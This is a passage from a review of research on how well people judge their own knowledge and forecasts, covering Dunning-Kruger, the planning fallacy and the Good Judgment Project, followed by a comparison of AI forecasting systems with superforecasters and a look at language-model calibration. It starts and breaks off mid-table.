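|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazancieux and colleagues, hierarchical | 181 | Four tasks, six pairs | 0.19 to 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.69 |
| Mazancieux and colleagues, each person separately | 172 | Four tasks, six pairs | | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Benwell and colleagues | 473 | Dots and populations | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Lee and colleagues, two-choice questions | 96 | Vision and memory | | 0.31 |
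| Lee and colleagues, yes-or-no questions in both tasks | 94 | Vision and memory | | 0.09 |

Part of the gap between the last two columns may come from measurement error. A few answers are enough to estimate average confidence reliably, but efficiency takes many more, so a true correlation in efficiency will look smaller than an equally strong one in confidence.

More recent studies also point to a weak general ability. In *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) planned their analysis in advance and tested people on vision, memory for events, and general knowledge about nutrition and the world economy. Different tasks shared up to 15–20% of the variation in metacognition, or correlations of about 0.4. The correlation was lowest between the two general knowledge tasks, although the researchers had matched them for difficulty and appearance. If metacognition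 depended mainly on the type of thinking, those two tasks should have had the highest correlation.

*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* combined ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 participants. A weak general ability and two more specific components best explained the correlations. One component covered perceptual tasks, and the other covered tasks such as memory and knowledge.

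Even a real correlation doesn't prove that people judge all their answers with the same mental process. Mood, attention or motivation could help a person answer and judge her answers in every task. Mazancieux and colleagues add in their 2023 review that efficiency is in practice not fully independent of how confident people are. Since confidence is similar across tasks, this overlap could make efficiency look more general than it is.

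Brain studies give more direct evidence about the mechanisms behind these judgments. For *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (2018), Morales, Lau and Fleming scanned 24 people while they judged their answers in a perceptual task and a memory task. They trained a program to recognize high and low confidence from brain activity in one task, then tested it on the other. The program worked across tasks when it used activity from a broad network along the midline of the brain, which suggests that some confidence signals are common to both. In the anterior prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, the patterns were specific to each task.

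A sample of 24 is too small to show much about differences between people, but the scans compare patterns within each person. Evidence from brain damage supports the scan results. The 2023 review describes a study of patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, who had poor insight into their perceptual answers but normal insight into their memories. The damage did not affect their accuracy or general level of confidence. Temporarily disrupting another area, the precuneus, with magnetic pulses changed insight into memory but not into vision. Self-assessment therefore seems to be, to some extent, several abilities rather than one.

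### Judging how well you did overall

A person can misjudge her quiz score even if she was fairly good at telling her right answers from her wrong ones. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Don Moore and Paul Healy, 2008) separates three mistakes that researchers had often treated as one. People overestimate themselves when they think they got eight answers right but got six. They overplace themselves when they wrongly think they did better than others. They are overprecise when they are too sure of what they believe, for example if they give ranges they are 90% sure contain the truth, but only half of them do.

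These mistakes don't always go together. When Moore and Healy gave people trivia quizzes, those who took hard quizzes tended to overestimate their scores but thought they had done worse than other people. Those who took easy quizzes tended to underestimate their scores but thought they had done better than others. Overprecision was more consistent than either of these errors.

Moore and Healy explained this pattern without assuming that people flatter themselves. People have imperfect information about their own scores and even less about other people's, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand. For example, suppose that everyone expects to get five out of ten. After the quiz, they move their estimate of their own score halfway from five to the truth, and their estimate of the average score a quarter of the way. If everyone in fact scores the same, the estimates are:

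| Quiz | Everyone's real score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of others' score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 | 3.5 | 4.25 | Overestimates own score, feels worse than others |
| Easy | 8 | 6.5 | 5.75 | Underestimates own score, feels better than others |

The hard–easy effect is the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Mazancieux and colleagues note that it also appears in confidence about single answers, in both general knowledge and perception. Noise can explain at least part of the effect here too. Someone who says "75%" after every answer will be 15 points overconfident on a quiz where she gets 60% right, and 15 points underconfident on one where she gets 90% right. People who track difficulty imperfectly will show a milder version of this pattern.

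The confidence scale adds to the effect. On a question with two possible answers, a person who is guessing should say 50%, which is the lowest rating many scales allow. Any error in her rating can then only raise it, so she will look overconfident even if she has no tendency to overrate herself.

This makes it risky to call someone overconfident based on one quiz. Similarly, if a person's forecasts concern harder questions than the test of her self-knowledge, she may look overconfident as a forecaster and modest about herself even if the two skills don't differ.

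### Are the unskilled unaware of it?

The best-known claim about self-assessment is that people who are bad at something are also bad at noticing it. Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but estimated that they were at the 62nd. The best students underrated themselves. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as to recognize an ungrammatical one, so those who lack it make mistakes and also fail to notice them. In support of this, they found that poor performers judged their logic results more accurately after a short course in logic.

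The pattern in the scores is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did and everyone guesses the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile, so its members will overrate themselves by about 48 points on average. The top quarter averages about the 88th, so its members will underrate themselves by only about 28. The graph will look like Kruger and Dunning's, even though the best and worst performers are equally unaware of how they did.

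Luck also contributes, because the bottom quarter on any test includes people who had a bad day, and their self-ratings may partly reflect how well they usually do. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that this effect, known as regression to the mean, could explain the pattern when combined with people's general tendency to think they are above average.

If that is right, the pattern should change with the difficulty of the test, because people tend to rate themselves below others on hard tasks. Suppose everyone now guesses the 35th percentile. The worst performers would be off by 23 points and the best by 53. In 2006, Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman found that the best performers on difficult tasks did misjudge their rank more than the worst. This reversal is hard to explain if a lack of skill causes people to misjudge themselves.

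Another test is to look for signs of poor insight that regression can't produce. If unskilled people know less about their own ability, their self-ratings should be more scattered than those of skilled people. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared the self-rated and measured intelligence of 929 people and didn't find this greater scatter.

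Measures of insight into single answers test the double-burden explanation more directly. Poor performers do have less information for judging their answers, just as Finn has less than Eva. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes earlier experiments on movement and memory in which unskilled people lacked insight, but this didn't seem to cause their inflated self-ratings. The paper then applies meta-d′ to the kind of intellectual task Kruger and Dunning had in mind, and reports that the double-burden explanation fails there too. So the unskilled may well be worse at spotting their mistakes, but that probably isn't why they rate themselves so highly.

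People who are better at a task don't always judge their own performance better. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, reanalysed 43 experiments in which 2,406 people studied words or pictures and predicted which ones they would remember. People who remembered more were slightly worse at telling which items they would remember, with a correlation of −0.10. They recalled many items they had expected to forget. The researchers found the same relationship in two new experiments, with 102 and 481 people.

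Many earlier studies had found instead that good learners judge themselves more accurately, but Hu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt them. Some measured the gap between a person's predicted and actual scores, which is misleading because the actual score is then part of both measures being compared. Others used multiple-choice tests, in which weak students guess more often. A student may correctly predict that she won't remember an answer and then guess it correctly, which makes her prediction look wrong. The new analysis included only tests in which people had to produce the answer themselves.

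### What carries over from one task to another

People's ratings of their own abilities are somewhat informative. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014), by Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan, combined 22 meta-analyses covering areas such as academic, athletic and professional skills, and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-rated and measured ability. Self-ratings were more accurate for specific abilities than for broad ones. For intelligence, Philipp Freund and Nadine Kasten's 2012 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.33. A correlation of 0.29 means self-ratings account for only about 8% of the variation in measured ability, so they are a poor way to choose the better of two candidates.

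These correlations could be perfect even if everyone overrated themselves by the same amount. Like efficiency for single answers, they are therefore closer to a measure of discrimination than of calibration.

The general level of confidence seems to be more of a personal trait. Benwell and colleagues found that people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident than others but just as accurate. People with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts were more confident but less accurate. Both patterns held for judgments about dots and about populations, two tasks with little in common.

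Experience can change what people believe about their abilities. In *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs*, 330 people rated their abilities before and after tests of memory, vision and general knowledge. Their confidence fell sharply in every area, but the changes in each area were partly independent of the changes in the others.

Someone who is too sure of her answers in one task will probably be too sure in others of similar difficulty, and a correction learned in one may help in the next. It is much less safe to assume that someone who can spot her wrong answers about history can also spot them about economics. Doing well in a forecasting tournament, where people answer many questions about future events, doesn't by itself show that a person can predict her own results.

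## Whether good human forecasters also know themselves well

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recorded its forecasters' predictions and how expert they felt on each question. Their forecasts were well calibrated, but their ratings of their own expertise did not indicate who was accurate. Other experiments, mostly with students, have tested how well people predict their own behavior.

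### Calibration in the tournament

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's volunteers made over three years. The 344 questions included whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a set date, and who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012. IARPA left out events that seemed almost certain to happen or not to happen. Forecasters gave a probability to every possible outcome of a question and could change these probabilities at any time. The researchers took the highest of these probabilities as the forecaster's confidence.

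The forecasters' average confidence was 65.4%, and the outcome they rated most likely happened 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points (the paper's abstract says 3%). People are usually more overconfident on general-knowledge quizzes. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) describes a 1977 experiment in which people got 63.8% of their answers right, almost the same share as the forecasters, but their confidence averaged 72.4%. The forecasters' better calibration therefore doesn't seem to come from easier questions, although some of the forecasting questions had more than two possible answers.

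Forecasters were least reliable when they were most certain. They claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true. Of the forecasts made with 95% confidence, 90% came true. Extreme forecasts were especially unreliable when people made them soon after a question opened.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability.

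| Group | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved the overconfidence of people working alone, mostly by making them less confident, and the effect lasted all year. Teamwork mainly made people more accurate. Even the forecasters who had neither training nor a team were only about half as overconfident as the people in the 1977 quiz.

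In this study, a forecaster's confidence in her pick came directly from her forecast, as in the implication argument, so the figures don't show whether she could also predict how well she would do at other tasks.

### Who gets feedback

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained. Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists American weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers as groups with little or no overconfidence, and all of them get regular feedback. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, add racetrack bettors to the list. They contrast these groups with three that are often overconfident: company executives predicting the stock market, doctors making diagnoses and cancer specialists forecasting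 clinical trial results. A doctor, for example, may never learn that she was wrong about a patient who went elsewhere.

The political experts Philip Tetlock followed for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* were persistently overconfident. Moore and colleagues point out that these experts had no timely, unambiguous feedback, no training in using probabilities and no reward for accuracy. The tournament forecasters had regular scores and a public ranking. But the two groups differed in so many ways that we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from feedback.

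People who get little feedback on their forecasts can be underconfident rather than overconfident. Kelly and Mandel describe an analysis of more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts, who rarely learn how their judgments turned out. The analysts were underconfident, and in related work underconfidence was greatest where analysts were likely to face the most pressure to answer for mistakes. An analyst who says "60%" when she could have said "90%" is harder to blame, but her forecast is less useful.

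Bridge is unusual because the players' forecasts are partly about their own play. In a 1987 study by the psychologist Gideon Keren, players estimated the chance that a contract would succeed, meaning that one side would win the number of tricks it had promised. The result depends on the cards and on how well the players use them. People can therefore become well calibrated about their own performance too, at least in a game they have played thousands of times and where they see the result within minutes.

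### What the most accurate forecasters have in common

The Good Judgment Project invited the top 2% of forecasters in each group to return the next season as "superforecasters". Researchers have since looked for ways to recognize such people sooner. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, studied 515 of the project's forecasters who had worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions in half and checked how well various measures from one half predicted accuracy on the other. They measured traits such as intelligence with separate tests.

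| Measure | Correlation with forecasting accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's combined forecast | 0.60 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Calibration | 0.36 |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Tests of reasoning and number skills | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Having an advanced degree | About 0 |
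| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Past accuracy is the best guide to future accuracy, though it becomes less useful over time. From one season to the next, forecasters' rankings correlated at only 0.37 to 0.44.

Discrimination, the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't, predicted accuracy better than calibration did. Atanasov and Himmelstein explain that most forecasters were fairly well calibrated, so the best ones stood out mainly by their discrimination. Discrimination depends more on knowing about the events than on knowing how far to trust oneself, so a high tournament rank is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it might seem.

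Some forecasters also took quizzes on politics and rated their confidence in each answer, so researchers could compare how well the same people judged their own knowledge and forecast events. Atanasov and Himmelstein report results from a later IARPA tournament with two groups, volunteers and paid online workers. People who were more overconfident on the quiz made less accurate forecasts, but the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.15, which means overconfidence accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy.

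Even that small link may not come from self-knowledge, because people who know more about politics will look less overconfident at a given level of confidence. Knowledge also predicted accuracy in both groups, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.11. In the first two seasons of the Good Judgment Project, the number of correct quiz answers predicted forecasting accuracy at least as well as calibration or discrimination on the same quiz.

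None of these quiz measures is metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts for how much a person knows. Atanasov and Himmelstein catalogued more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill, but metacognitive efficiency is not among them. A direct test would give each tournament forecaster a few hundred quiz questions and compare their efficiency with their forecasting scores.

### Feeling like an expert

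Forecasters in the project rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 on every question they answered. The ratings were consistent, with a correlation of 0.97 between a person's ratings on one half of their questions and the other half. But among the 404 forecasters with ratings, Atanasov and Himmelstein found no correlation between the ratings and accuracy, whereas Zell and Krizan's review found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-rated and measured ability. Because the ratings were stable but unrelated to accuracy, they seem to reflect a personal trait, much like people's general level of confidence in laboratory tasks.

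One possible explanation is that the forecasters judged their expertise correctly but expertise didn't help much. Political knowledge correlated with accuracy at only 0.10, so ratings that perfectly tracked quiz scores would have had the same weak correlation. But Moore and colleagues found much the same result in all three years, even though the wording of the question changed from year to year and in the third year it asked how confident people were in their forecasts.

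On average, the forecasters underrated their expertise relative to one another. In the second year, they rated it by saying which fifth of the forecasters on a question they belonged to, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Accurate ratings would have averaged 3, but theirs averaged 2.44. Yet the same people were slightly overconfident in their forecasts. Moore and Healy found this combination of overconfidence and modesty on hard quizzes, and IARPA had chosen its questions to be hard.

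Forecasters' probabilities were a better guide to their accuracy than their self-ratings of expertise. Forecasters whose first forecasts were closer to 0 or 100% tended to be slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.15. They discriminated better and were hardly any worse calibrated. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore advise anyone looking for confident forecasters to look at how extreme their forecasts are and ignore their self-rated expertise.

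### Confidence about facts and about the future

Before forecasting tournaments, psychologists mostly studied calibration with general-knowledge questions, such as whether London or New York is farther north. If people judge their answers to such questions the same way they judge their forecasts, researchers could use a quiz to identify who will be overconfident about the future.

In *Subjective confidence in forecasts* (1982), Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked people how confident they were in forecasts. The results closely resembled those from earlier general-knowledge quizzes. People were more often right when they were more confident, but their accuracy rose more slowly than their confidence. A substantial minority never claimed to be certain of any forecast, and these people were also better calibrated. Fischhoff and MacGregor concluded that similar processes produce confidence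 in forecasts and in general knowledge. But similar average results don't show that the same people are overconfident about both facts and the future.

At about the same time, George Wright and Ayleen Wisudha found instead that people were better calibrated about future events than about general knowledge. Sarah Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips objected in a 1982 review that the knowledge questions had been harder. Because of the hard–easy effect, that alone could make people look more overconfident about facts.

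Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, asked the same people to predict basketball games and answer general-knowledge questions. According to Plous, the knowledge questions produced relatively high overconfidence. Difficulty can't explain that result, because participants got more of the knowledge questions right, and the hard–easy effect predicts less overconfidence on easier questions.

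One possible reason is that the uncertainty of a basketball game is obvious. Anyone who follows sport has seen the better team lose, but a wrong memory can feel just like a right one. Quiz writers may also favour questions with surprising answers, which mislead people who rely on sensible rules of thumb. New York has colder winters than London, for example, but London is farther north. If the second explanation is right, some of the overconfidence in quizzes comes from the choice of questions rather than from poor self-knowledge.

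According to Plous, overconfidence in Ronis and Yates's study also depended on how the researchers asked for probabilities. To compare forecasting with self-assessment fairly, researchers therefore need to use questions of similar difficulty, choose them in the same way, and ask for confidence in the same way.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

Forecasters can also be asked what other forecasters will say, and whether those forecasts will be better than their own. In Helmer, Zhu and colleagues' *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, people made their own forecasts, predicted what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say, and could then revise their own forecasts. Finally, they chose the set of forecasts they thought was most accurate.

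The logical choice is always one's own forecasts. Suppose Hana gives an event a 60% chance but expects a superforecaster to say 80%. If she thinks 80% is the better forecast, she should adopt it herself. Her prediction of the superforecaster's answer draws only on what she already knows, so once she has revised her forecast, she has no reason to prefer another set of forecasts.

Helmer and colleagues report that people who ranked their own forecasts first tended to be more accurate. People who predicted others' forecasts well also made much better forecasts themselves. Some evidence suggested that thinking about what others would say improved people's own forecasts.

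How a forecaster ranks her own forecasts against others' mainly shows whether she has put everything she knows into them. A poor forecaster who follows the logic will rank her own first, and so will a conceited one, so the ranking doesn't establish that good forecasters know they are good. Asking forecasters to predict their Brier scores or their rank would test self-knowledge more directly.

### Predicting what you will do

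The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own tasks to take less time than they do, even when similar tasks have run late before. For their 1994 paper *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their final-year theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days and took 55, which was longer than the 49 days they had estimated if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had thought most likely.

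People make similar mistakes about other parts of their lives. In 1990, Robert Vallone and colleagues asked university students to predict what they would do in the coming months, such as whether they would drop a course. The students were 84% sure of their predictions on average, but were wrong nearly twice as often as that implies. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong about 15% of the time. Forecasters in the IARPA tournament were wrong about as often when they were certain (16% of the time), but they were much better calibrated overall.

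The usual explanation is that people neglect base rates, or how often something happens in similar cases, when they think about themselves. Suppose Ivan has finished four of his last ten reports on time. A colleague who knew only this would say he has a 40% chance of finishing the next one on time. Ivan instead thinks about his plan for the week, sees nothing wrong with it, and says 80%. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy, called Ivan's approach the inside view and his colleague's the outside view.

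Several findings support this explanation:

- When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting, the students talked mostly about their plans and seldom about past projects. They blamed earlier delays on one-off problems, which made those delays seem irrelevant to the next project.
- Students who had to connect their past experience to the current task no longer predicted that they would finish too early.
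- In the study by Vallone and colleagues, students were most overconfident when they predicted that they would do something most students didn't do.

Wishful thinking may also contribute. In a 1997 study, Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald found that people who expected a tax refund predicted earlier filing dates than other people did, but didn't file much earlier.

If neglect of base rates is the problem, people should predict others more accurately than themselves, because they have no detailed plan for others to think about. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning tested this in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000). Before a charity flower sale at their university, 83% of students said they would buy at least one flower, but they expected only 56% of other students to do so. In fact 43% did, so the students overestimated others by 13 points and themselves by 40. In further experiments, people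 used information about how others had behaved to predict their peers, but not to predict themselves.

Outsiders aren't always more accurate. In one of Buehler and colleagues' experiments, people overestimated how long someone else would take to finish a task. In Epley and Dunning's 2006 experiments, people overestimated how likely they were to do desirable things such as voting, while their peers' predictions about them were nearly unbiased. But people's own predictions better distinguished those who did these things from those who didn't.

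An invented version of the flower sale shows how both can be true. Suppose that 83 of 100 students say they will buy a flower, 43 do, and all the buyers are among the 83. Three ways of predicting each student then give these Brier scores:

| Prediction for each student | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% for those who say yes, 0% for those who say no | 0.40 |
| 43% for everyone | 0.25 |
| 52% for those who say yes, 0% for those who say no | 0.21 |

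The students' own predictions are the worst, because 40 of them are certain and wrong. The base rate is much better, even though it gives every student the same probability. The best method combines the two. It keeps what the students know about who might buy but corrects their confidence. The students are in the same position as Cara in the earlier example.

None of these experiments tested whether good forecasters avoid the planning fallacy. They might, since the Good Judgment Project trained people to start with how often similar events had happened. But Epley and Dunning's students used base rates to predict how other people would behave and didn't apply them to themselves. A forecaster who uses base rates for elections could likewise expect her own next project to be an exception.

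### Does calibration training carry over?

If forecasting and self-assessment are the same skill, practice at one should improve the other. In a study published in 1980, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people hours of practice at judging how likely their own answers were to be right, with detailed feedback after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. Learning this fast suggests people were making a simple adjustment, such as saying 70% where they would have said 80%.

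Kelly and Mandel found stronger evidence of a simple adjustment. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course that takes three to four hours. One exercise asks learners to choose between a bet that pays $1,000 if their answer is right and a wheel spin that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Someone who says "80%" but prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower her figure until the two bets seem equally good. The course also tells learners to imagine that their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

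In both tests, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities had more people, and said how sure they were. For each of 20 cities, they also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained its population. Before the course, they were overconfident on the ranges, which were too narrow, and underconfident on the statements. The course made them much better calibrated on the ranges and more underconfident on the statements.

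The analysts became less confident on both tasks after the course. If they had become better at judging what they knew, their confidence should have fallen on the ranges but risen on the statements. Their accuracy on the statements also fell, from 80% to 76%, though this could be chance. They still became more underconfident on the statements, so their confidence must have fallen by more than their accuracy. Kelly and Mandel point out that the course would have looked highly effective if judged only on the ranges, and harmful if judged only on the statements.

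Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The correlations were −0.06 for the size of their calibration errors and −0.10 for over- or underconfidence, neither distinguishable from zero, even though both tasks concerned city populations. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because a change between two 20-question tests is a noisy measure and 70 people is a small sample. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the course. But Kelly and Mandel cite earlier work by Keren and others in which calibration also carried over poorly between tasks.

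The Good Judgment Project had a more hopeful result. It gave some forecasters an hour of training, which included a quiz where they rated their confidence in their answers and then saw how accurate they had been. Their forecasts of world events were better calibrated for the following year. Because the researchers assigned the training at random, it must have caused the improvement. But the training also taught people to use base rates, average different opinions and use statistical models, any of which could have helped. To find out whether practising self-assessment mattered, researchers would need to compare the forecasts of a group given only the quiz with those of a group given no training.

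## How well language models forecast events

The best AI forecasting systems now predict events about as accurately as superforecasters. Their builders give a language model search tools, combine several estimates and often adjust the final probability. These additions can make the system well calibrated even if the model itself is overconfident.

### How an AI forecaster works

One question in a 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before March 15. A typical system would handle it in five steps:

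1. **Break up the question.** The system built by Cassi AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes, first generates sub-questions and search queries. For OpenAI, it might ask how long other companies took to file.
2. **Search for evidence.** The system retrieves recent news and drops whatever is old or irrelevant. In many newer systems, the model reads the first results and then decides what to look up next.
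3. **Estimate.** *FutureEval Spring Results*, a report from the forecasting platform Metaculus, prints the instructions that its own bots follow. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The instructions also point out that the world usually changes slowly.
4. **Combine several estimates.** Metaculus's bots forecast each question five times and pool the results. In the system that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes, several copies of a model research the question separately, and a "supervisor" model runs further searches to settle their disagreements.
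5. **Correct the result.** The AIA system finally passes its probability through a formula that adjusts for past errors.

Language models forecast much better when they can search. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of its own experiments and other research, reports that removing search from the AIA system made its Brier score 3.6 times worse in a live test. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models without search on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the overall share of events that happened would have scored about 0.216. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

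In the first four seasons of Metaculus's tournaments, where bots can search, the choice of model made the biggest difference. A newer model's better reasoning may help mainly when the model has fresh evidence.

### Level with the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026 the Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on the market questions.

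For Cassi, the test gave a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. The Forecasting Research Institute judged the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, though they don't prove parity, because a test can miss a real difference.

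Metaculus runs a more direct contest called FutureEval. It picks the ten bots that did best on one set of questions and compares their combined forecast with that of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") on another set. The score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the bots gave that outcome 60% and the Pros gave it 50%, the bots score about +18.

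| Season | Bot team's average score | Were the Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives the latest figures. The Pros led the bots by only 0.26 points, which is the lead they would get by giving the actual outcome a probability of 50.13% whenever the bots gave it 50%. The p-value was 0.935, so the result provides no evidence that either team was better. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

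### The 2024 baseline and the market price

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but its main objection is sound. ForecastBench's superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and the Institute compares them statistically with systems that answered different questions two years later. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had found that forecasters do better in teams.

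The Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

FutureEval avoids most of these problems. In the spring season, the Pros answered the same questions as the bots at about the same time. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead in Metaculus's contests as evidence for human forecasters. The two reports published since show that this lead has almost disappeared. But FutureEval's questions resolve within months, so they don't show who is better at long-range forecasts.

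Another objection is that AI systems may owe their scores to market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price for each market question, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. After allowing for the few that would beat the market by luck among so many entries, Dominus found that 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

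That standard is slightly harsh, because forecasters saw a price that was ten days older. But 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard also did no better than someone who copied the older price.

The Institute's own test models, which had no access to news, forecast better when given the market price. Dominus reports that they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

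The superforecasters also saw market prices, so this objection applies to them too. Because other people had singled out Cassi's system and the superforecasters before the analysis, Dominus also tested those two without adjusting for the chance that some of the hundreds of entries would do well by luck. Both beat the market, Cassi by 0.022 Brier points and the superforecasters by 0.017. The price comparison therefore gives no reason to rank the superforecasters above Cassi, but it does show that most AI entries add nothing to the public price. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often land near a good market price.

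Good Judgment offers some evidence that people can still spot a market's errors. It cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied on market data in its written reasoning. In September 2025, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut while the market's implied probability was in the low 90s percent, and the cut came. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that superforecasters had a better Brier score than the market on 16 races (0.086 against 0.101), assuming that the Democrat won the uncalled race in Alaska. But a national swing can move many Senate races at once, so the 16 races amounted to far fewer independent tests, and the comparison included no AI system.

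Language models' parity with human forecasters on ordinary questions may not extend to other kinds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Institute had found AI systems much worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. AI systems and top human forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. The occurrence of a single 5% event doesn't prove miscalibration, but Alexander describes forecasters underestimating AI progress year after year.

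### KalshiBench: how overconfident were the models of 2025?

A good accuracy score doesn't guarantee good calibration. ForecastBench and FutureEval rank forecasters by a score that combines calibration with discrimination. Murphy's formula implies that a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.09 has a calibration error of at most 0.09. Because that error is squared, forecasts could still typically differ from observed frequencies by 30 percentage points.

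Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured calibration separately. Nel built KalshiBench from questions on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, and tested five models on 300 events settled in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models had no search tools. Nel instructed them to be calibrated, to answer "yes" or "no", and then to rate their confidence that the answer was "yes" from 0 to 100.

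Nel reported expected calibration errors (ECE) from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and concluded that only Claude beat a constant forecast of the base rate. But the published tables suggest that some models did not follow the instruction as intended. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a confidence of at least 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, so it seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave. If it said "no" with 90% confidence and the event didn't happen, Nel's scoring would count a good forecast as a very bad one.

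The model's most confident forecasts fit this explanation. Of the events it seemed to give at least a 90% chance, only 34% happened, but its yes-or-no answers at that level of confidence were right 72% of the time.

A fairer measure is overconfidence, which is the same whether a model expresses 90% confidence in "no" as 90 or as 10.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Confidence of 50% or more | Published ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
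|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
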